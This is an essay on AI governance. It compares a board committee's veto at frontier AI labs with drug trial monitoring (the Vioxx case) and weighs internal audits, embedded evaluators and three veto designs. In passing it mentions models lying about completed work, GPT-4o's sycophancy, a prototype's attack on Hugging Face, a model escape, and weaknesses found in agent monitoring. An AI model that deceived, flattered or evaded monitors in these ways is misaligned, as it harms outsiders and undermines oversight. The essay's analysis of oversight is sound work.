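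Suppose that a trial has two groups of equal size, one taking a new drug and the other a placebo, and that the committee counts serious heart problems. If the drug has no effect on the heart, each new case is equally likely to come from either group, like a coin toss. The committee decides to look after 20 cases and recommend stopping if at least 16 are in the drug group. The chance that it would stop a harmless drug is the number of ways to get 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 heads in 20 tosses, divided by the number of all possible results:

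(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 1,048,576 = 0.6 percent

The committee plans a second look after 40 cases. The table treats each look separately and shows how the rule would perform.

| Cases so far | Stop if the drug group has at least | Chance of stopping a harmless drug | Chance of stopping a drug that triples the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 41% |
| 40 | 28 | 0.8% | 82% |

The first look would miss a dangerous drug more often than it caught one. A looser limit would catch more, but it would also stop useful drugs by chance more often, and every extra look adds to the risk of a false alarm. The committee and the sponsor therefore settle the limits and the number of looks before anyone has seen the results, so that neither can pick a limit to suit them.

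Tests at training checkpoints have the same problem. If a developer runs five tests at each of four checkpoints, and each test has an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm during the run is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33 percent. Ending the run for good after any alarm would therefore be too strict. An automatic pause followed by a quick retest would be much less disruptive.

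Counting cases also suits a model's tendencies, such as how often it lies about completed work, better than its dangerous abilities. Those need a different rule, because one confirmed break-in to a well-defended system proves that the model is capable of it, whereas 20 failed attempts may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

A data monitoring committee is weaker than a safety veto in one respect, because it normally makes a recommendation and the sponsor decides. However, it sees the results before the people who have money at stake. At an AI company, the people with money at stake see them first. Hiding the results from engineers would be impractical, since they need the logs to find faults. But an outside evaluator could send its findings on each checkpoint directly to the directors and to the company at the same time.

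### Approval, and what followed for Vioxx

After phase 3, the sponsor applies for permission to sell the drug, and the FDA judges whether its benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. After approval, the FDA can still demand more studies, change the drug's label or have the drug taken off the market. Companies are slow to deliver the later studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed 26 of the 85 promised studies five years later. A committee that approves an AI model's release on a promise of further tests should therefore set a date on which the approval lapses if the results have not arrived.

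The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Merck had designed it to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers, and a trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis, published in 2000, confirmed that it was. But in the same trial, 20 people taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four taking the older drug naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart.

Only four heart attacks occurred on naproxen, so at least 16 of the first 20 must have been on Vioxx. Since the two groups were almost equal in size, the rule in the example above would have recommended stopping. But the researchers had designed the trial to count stomach injuries, and a stopping rule for heart attacks would have helped only if somebody had thought of that risk beforehand. Similarly, none of OpenAI's launch tests for the 2025 update to GPT-4o measured sycophancy.

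The FDA added information about heart risks to Vioxx's label in 2002. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after the monitoring committee of another trial had recommended stopping that trial. It compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 people. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems had affected 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. By the time Merck withdrew Vioxx, roughly 80 million people worldwide had taken it.

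After the withdrawal, patients could stop taking Vioxx, but heart damage and deaths that had already occurred could not be reversed. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA safety official, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The true number is uncertain because the estimate applies risks from studies to millions of prescriptions.

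Withdrawing Vioxx also could not show which patients it had harmed. In the placebo trial, about 20 of the 46 cases among patients taking Vioxx would probably not have happened without the drug, but no doctor could tell which 20. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits.

The harm from Vioxx went on for five years partly because heart attacks are common in older people, so doctors had little reason to suspect a painkiller when a patient had one. The TGN1412 reaction, by contrast, was unmistakable within hours. An AI model could also do harm that is hard to notice. If it made a common mistake slightly more frequent, such as a security flaw in customers' software, individual complaints would not reveal the pattern. The developer could look for it by leaving some customers on the old model for a few weeks and comparing the two groups, but as with Vioxx,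 this would help only if the developer measured the right thing.

### Proposals to approve AI like drugs

At a congressional hearing in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested having a regulator like the FDA weigh the risks and benefits of AI systems before large-scale deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, looked to the FDA for ways to oversee foundation models, which are general models that other companies build into their products. *Certified Safe* (2024) argued that governments should seriously consider approval for frontier models and listed seven preparatory measures, three of them urgent.

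Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell are more doubtful. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. For this to work, the regulator has to know what product it is judging, which companies are making it and whether they have done the tests. The tests also have to measure the risk. Carpenter and Ezell find that drugs mostly meet these conditions and frontier AI so far does not.

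A drug's sponsor seeks approval for a particular molecule to treat a particular disease. A general model has no single use, and customers can change it by fine-tuning it or connecting it to new tools. It may then be unclear whether they are still using the product the regulator approved, or whether a problem in one version also exists in the others.

This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a use not on its label, so the FDA does not control every use either. An AI developer can also write a safety case for a stated use and setting. The greater difference may be that patients usually get prescription drugs through a trained doctor, whereas anyone can use a chatbot directly.

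Risk is harder to measure for AI than for drugs. Drug researchers know many of the likely dangers, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur from thousands of patients. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI. The FDA often accepts an indirect measure, such as tumour size, in place of survival, which matters most to patients. Tests of dangerous AI abilities also rely on indirect measures, such as using success at hacking puzzles to estimate the ability to attack a hospital. Researchers can compare tumour size with survival in past patients, but they have no past AI catastrophes to check a hacking score against.

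For these reasons, the AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* argues that drug-style review suits particular applications better than the general models they are built on. A regulator could ask whether a program that reads X-rays finds tumours. For the general models, AI Now thinks financial regulation may be a better guide, because it deals with risks that spread through a whole system.

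Reviewing only applications would leave out models that never become products, such as the prototype in the Hugging Face attack. Carpenter and Ezell note that a thief could run a failed model, while a failed drug left on a shelf is unlikely to be stolen and used. They ask whether a regulator should therefore also approve large training runs, some later modifications or the operation of big data centres. Kwon and Casper observe that drug companies must give the FDA their trial plans and results before and during testing, whereas most legal duties for AI begin at external release.

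Carpenter and Ezell do not consider the obstacles permanent. When American drug law began in 1906, regulators could remove most products only after they were on sale. The law added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Regulators learned what to test for over decades, often after disasters. The authors concede that learning about AI this way would be dangerous if society could not recover from the first disaster.

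A board committee does not have to find hidden developers or write a definition of "new model" that suits a whole industry, and it can change its own definition after a month if that proves too narrow. It would still lack a reliable measure of the worst risks.

A further objection to the comparison with drugs is that AI can harm outsiders. A volunteer in a drug trial has normally agreed to take part, and a patient who accepts the risk of a medicine also hopes to benefit from it. Some medical risks spread to other people, as when overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, but the person who takes a drug usually bears most of the danger. Hugging Face was neither a customer using OpenAI's prototype nor a participant in the test, so counting side effects among the model's users would have missed the attack.

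A committee could model its treatment of such cases on the FDA's exception for emergency research. Management could go ahead with tests confined to the company's own isolated machines once a set time had passed without an objection from the directors. If a failure could affect people who had never agreed to take part, management would have to wait for the committee's written consent.

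## The decisions compared: what a board can see and what can be undone

Nuclear and drug regulators make companies wait for permission at a few chosen moments. A board committee that wants to do the same at an AI developer has to choose among decisions that differ in who makes them, how often they come up and how much damage a mistake can do. The table compares these decisions on five questions. The answers describe the largest American developers in 2026, as far as outsiders can tell.

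| Decision | Who decides, and how often | Can the board learn of it beforehand? | Evidence by then | What the company can undo | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Research leaders and executives, about once per generation of models | Yes, from the chip reservation | Forecasts of ability; direct checks of security | Nearly everything except the money spent and what researchers learn | Weeks of lead over rivals |
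| Continuing a run | Research leaders, at every checkpoint | Only if a rule requires notice | Tests of the checkpoint | The company can return to an older checkpoint | Lost time |
| Testing with reduced safeguards | Researchers and on-call staff, often several tests at once | Rarely | Earlier tests and incident records | The test itself, but not a break-in at another company | Less knowledge of the model |
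| Internal deployment | Managers, with frequent changes to access | At management's discretion | Research-stage tests and small trials | Access, but not all the work the model has done | Slower research |
| Hosted release | Top executives, every month or two | Usually, though previews and updates can slip past | Tests of the finished model | Access, but not harm already done | Later revenue |
| Opening a model to fine-tuning | Product managers, a few times a year | Yes, if a rule names it | Trial attacks by the company's own staff | Variants, but not their answers or copies trained on them | Some customers switch to open models |
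| Delivering weights to a partner | Executives, rarely | Yes, if the board sees the contract | Tests, unless the contract covers future models | Little, without the partner's help | A lost deal or a broken contract |
| Publishing weights | Executives, rarely | Yes | Tests after malicious fine-tuning | Nothing | Later benefits from an open model |

The table leaves out the computing budget, which contains little about the safety of any particular model.

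### Dated decisions and continuous ones

Some decisions produce paperwork weeks in advance, because a company has to reserve chips for a large training run, prepare a product launch or negotiate the delivery of model weights. Requiring the company to notify the committee would probably be enough to make these decisions visible. Hosted releases fit this group least well because they have become so frequent.

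AI developers continually run tests, save checkpoints and change employees' access. A dangerous decision can look much like a routine one, as OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking tests did in July. A committee can approve fine-tuning jobs only by category, because there are too many to review individually.

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability only once the model has it, so a board that waits for proof accepts some of the risk it wanted to prevent. Before training, the board has only forecasts of what the model will do. An early vote should therefore focus on the company's own security and monitoring.

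Some decisions that are hard to reverse are also hard to see, which complicates a board's task. Publishing weights is easy to see, but running a test that could reach outside systems is not, and neither is using a new model to help build its successor. The company may do lasting damage through either of these choices without anyone thinking it worth reporting to a director.

### Why irreversibility makes a veto worth more

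Economists have an argument for being stricter about irreversible steps. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the future benefits were uncertain. Because development cannot be undone, waiting lets the decision-maker learn more while still being able to build later. They showed that an irreversible project should therefore meet a higher standard than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits, even if the decision-maker is indifferent to risk. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives is called option value.

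An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose releasing a model is worth 100 to society, but there is a 5 percent chance that the model is harmful and does 3,000 in damage. A check costs 5, catches 80 percent of harmful models and never flags a safe one.

The check flags 4 percent of models, and the company releases the other 96 percent, so the expected benefit is 96. One percent of all models are harmful but pass the check. The right-hand column shows the result if the company can withdraw a harmful model in time to avert 90 percent of the damage, which leaves expected damage of 300.

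| | Nothing can be undone | Withdrawal averts 90% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release without the check | 100 − 0.05 × 3,000 = −50 | 100 − 0.05 × 300 = 85 |
| Release only if the check finds nothing | 96 − 0.01 × 3,000 − 5 = 61 | 96 − 0.01 × 300 − 5 = 88 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

The check improves the expected result by 111 if the harm is permanent, but only by 3 if the company can avert most of it. Some of the 111 comes from avoiding a release that already had a negative expected result. A prudent board would refuse that release even without the check and get 0, so for that board the check adds only 61.

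The same figures show how much delay a check can justify. If the harm is permanent, checking is better than refusing as long as the loss from checking is less than 66. If withdrawal works, checking is better than releasing at once only if that loss is less than 8. If each week of delay loses 2, the committee could justify checking a permanent step for up to 33 weeks but a reversible one for only four.

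False alarms also matter more for reversible steps. If the check also flagged one safe model in ten and the company withheld those models, it would lose another 9.5. The result would fall to 51.5 for a permanent release, which is still far better than refusing, and to 78.5 for a reversible release, which is worse than releasing without any check.

No director will know that the chance of harm is 5 percent, and the example suggests that this ignorance matters most when a release is permanent. Without a check, a permanent release is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 3.3 percent. If the release can be withdrawn effectively, the limit is 33 percent. Directors who cannot tell a 2 percent risk from a 5 percent risk can therefore safely approve the reversible release, but they have good reason to wait before approving the permanent one.

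The argument so far supports testing, but the case for a veto also depends on who bears the harm. Suppose the company gets the whole benefit of 100 but bears only 2 percent of the damage, or 60, and outsiders bear the rest. If the harm is permanent, releasing the model without the check is worth 97 to the company, and using the check is worth 90.4. Even a model that failed the check would bring the company 40. Executives who looked only at the company's finances would therefore skip the check, and would release the model even if somebody else tested it and found it harmful.

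The example exaggerates, because real executives also care about the law, their reputations and other people. But it shows why a body outside management should control the decision when a mistake could permanently harm people who have no say in it.

Option value can also be a reason to go ahead. A company that waits may lose its lead to a less careful rival and never regain it. A committee should count that risk against refusing but ask for evidence that the lead is at stake, since a company could use the same claim to justify skipping any test.

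### Internal auditors who report to the board

A committee can use its veto only if it hears about decisions in time, and OpenAI's committee has depended mostly on management for information. In many large organisations, directors also hear from internal auditors, who check whether the company's controls work and report directly to the board, so the managers they examine do not decide what the directors hear.

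*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposed that AI companies have internal auditors. The auditors would look for ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. The OpenAI employees who warned executives about unmonitored tests could have taken their concern to such an auditor.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out the details. A chief audit executive would propose a plan of audits, and the board would approve it. The audits could examine the company at three levels:

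- Model audits check whether tests of dangerous abilities are valid and whether safeguards block harmful answers. They give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date quickly.
- System audits check whether access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response work in live use. These controls change more slowly than models do.
- Governance audits check who can approve a release, who can override a safety decision and whether warnings reach the right people. They cost the least and stay valid the longest.

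The system and governance audits would probably be the most useful to a committee with a veto. Directors can get evidence about a finished model from a pre-release review, but it may not occur to anyone to tell them that the company does not monitor a whole class of tests. An auditor who compared the list of tests with the monitoring records could find this gap in days.

It is harder to decide how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases occur about every 110 days, so a company that audited its controls once a year would release about three models between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different areas at different intervals, with quick reviews when something changes. More frequent audits keep the board better informed but take up more of the safety teams' time.

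The company could hire its own auditors, pay an outside firm, or have an internal chief auditor work with outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement because it brings in some outside judgment while letting the company restrict its most sensitive information to a few people. The auditors' independence would still be fragile. The 2023 paper warns that senior management can capture internal auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. The committee could reduce the risk of capture by controlling the chief auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal.

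AI companies may need something of this kind anyway. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for telling the board, or an equivalent body, whether they are managing severe risks adequately. But Gomez and colleagues note that the code lets companies decide who does this work. An audit examines practices after the company has adopted them, so it would not warn the committee that somebody was about to restart a test.

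### Evaluators embedded in the company

Outside evaluators with access to the company's systems could notice such a restart sooner. Most outside evaluators have tested models through an external connection, much as a customer would. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators would use the company's systems, interview staff, read incident reports and attend meetings where employees decide whether to deploy a model or escalate a warning. They could then compare what the company does with its written rules.

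The paper recommends a continuous presence because a company's models and safeguards change between visits. The American nuclear regulator already keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and federal bank supervisors maintain a permanent presence at the largest banks.

AI companies began on a much smaller scale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR's evaluators access to their most capable internal models for a pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In a related exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that METR thought an outsider would have been unlikely to discover. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours of hearing about it.

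METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar pilot between 21 July and 11 August, and the two researchers also found weaknesses in its monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the researchers had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

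These pilots are good evidence that a few outsiders can find faults a company's own staff have missed. They are weaker evidence that a permanent programme would prevent accidents, because they were short and covered only part of each company. Charnock and colleagues add that METR's public account of the Anthropic pilot describes no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix a weakness.

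Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team's six members can use the company's offices and internal tools. They may publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design.

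In METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but readers cannot judge METR's reasoning without the evidence.

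A board committee could avoid this problem. Directors already have a duty to keep the company's secrets, so evaluators could give them the unredacted report. This would be especially useful when the evaluators disagree with management. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. A part-time director could easily have missed those flaws.

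OpenAI has granted less access, according to thezvi. The newsletter welcomes the company's November agreements with four evaluation groups but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report any refusal to confirm.

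Money can also compromise an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to work as an embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Other evaluators have published a letter opposing significant commercial ties of this kind. Companies, meanwhile, worry that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest having evaluators work on company-owned computers and observe a waiting period before joining a competitor.

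They would have evaluators report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, and then take serious or unresolved concerns to the board. This gives management a fair chance to fix faults, but a committee with a veto may need the findings sooner. Evaluators could report to the directors and management together, and call the committee's chair at once if they learned of a planned restart after an escape.

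### How many votes each design would need

Better information would let a committee act in more places, but directors would still have limited time. The next table counts the votes in a hypothetical year at a large developer under three designs: a veto on release alone, a veto at every stage, and a few votes at steps that are hard to reverse, with standing conditions for the decisions in between. In this example, each vote takes a director ten hours of reading and discussion.

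| Decisions put to a vote | Release alone | Every stage | A few votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted releases | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Publishing weights or delivering them to a partner | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Starting large training runs | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Continuing after a checkpoint test | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Restarting after a serious breach | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Tests with reduced safeguards | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Wider internal access to a model | 0 | 30 | 4 |
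| Opening models or methods to fine-tuning | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Approving or weakening standing conditions | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total votes | 9 | 290 | 22 |
| Hours per director | 90 | 2,900 | 220 |

The totals depend on the invented counts, but there would have to be far fewer tests before a part-time committee could vote on all of them.

### A veto on release alone

The best reason to limit the veto to release is still that directors would judge a finished model on a known date. Much of the review could happen while engineers prepared the launch, so it would cause little delay. Researchers could keep improving the next model, and a refusal would not put the company far behind its competitors technically. This is also the only design with public evidence that a frontier developer's committee has used its power.

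The main objection to a release veto is that many of the worst dangers in 2026 arose before release or without one. The veto could even make this problem worse. If executives expect the committee to refuse a powerful model, they have a reason to keep it inside the company and use it for research. Customers would then be protected from the model, but the veto would not protect anyone from the company's own use of it.

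A late refusal is also harder to make, as it was for the regulators who faced a finished reactor at Shoreham.

### A veto at every stage

A veto at every stage would give the committee several chances to catch a mistake. If three independent reviews each caught half of all harmful models, only one in eight would get past all three. Management also could not avoid the committee by calling a release a preview or a deployment a test, because the committee would vote either way. An early refusal would save the company the cost of finishing a model it could not use.

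The reviews would not be independent in practice if directors relied on the same managers for evidence each time. Directors would also have too much to read. In the invented year, each would need 2,900 hours to read it all, about a year and a half of full-time work.

Full-time directors with their own staff could handle more votes, but the votes would still cause delay. If a model had to pass 12 votes in a row between the start of training and its release, and each took three days, the company would lose 36 days, or 40 percent of a 90-day lead over its nearest rival. If this happened with each generation, a less careful company could move in front, and the committee would have no power over that company.

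A law that made every developer wait equally long would reduce this problem, at least among companies the law could reach, but it would not reduce the number of decisions. Votes on routine tests might also make safety worse, because researchers could respond by running fewer tests or combining several risky ones in one request.

### A few votes, with standing conditions in between

The third design has directors decide where waiting is most valuable and relies on rules where speed matters. The committee would vote before the company published dangerous weights, gave its most capable model broad internal access or restarted work after a serious breach. Between those votes, staff could work without asking permission as long as they met conditions the committee had approved. A breach of those conditions would stop the work automatically.

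This would require 22 votes in the invented year, or one about every two and a half weeks. Quarterly meetings would not be enough, but a committee with a small staff could manage it. A typical model might need three votes, on starting its training, using it widely inside the company and releasing it. At three days each, the votes would take nine days, or a tenth of a 90-day lead instead of two-fifths. Management could prepare for some of them while other work continued.

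Its main weakness is that someone has to write the conditions before knowing what will go wrong. OpenAI's launch tests, for instance, missed GPT-4o's sycophancy. A company can also become much less safe through small changes, each of which meets the conditions. For example, a manager might give an internal model access to one more system every week, and no single change would be large enough for a vote.

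The committee could make its approvals expire and limit the total change allowed before another vote. Auditors could check whether staff follow the conditions, and embedded evaluators could look for dangers the conditions do not cover. Without those checks, directors would hand most decisions back to management and have to trust it to report its own breaches.

No AI developer is known to have tried the whole arrangement, so its advantages are partly theoretical. The third design still seems the most promising, because a release veto misses too much and a veto at every stage requires more attention than directors can give. A committee could also introduce it gradually, beginning with votes on publishing weights and on restarts after an escape, then adding others as its auditors and evaluators learned where the conditions were failing.
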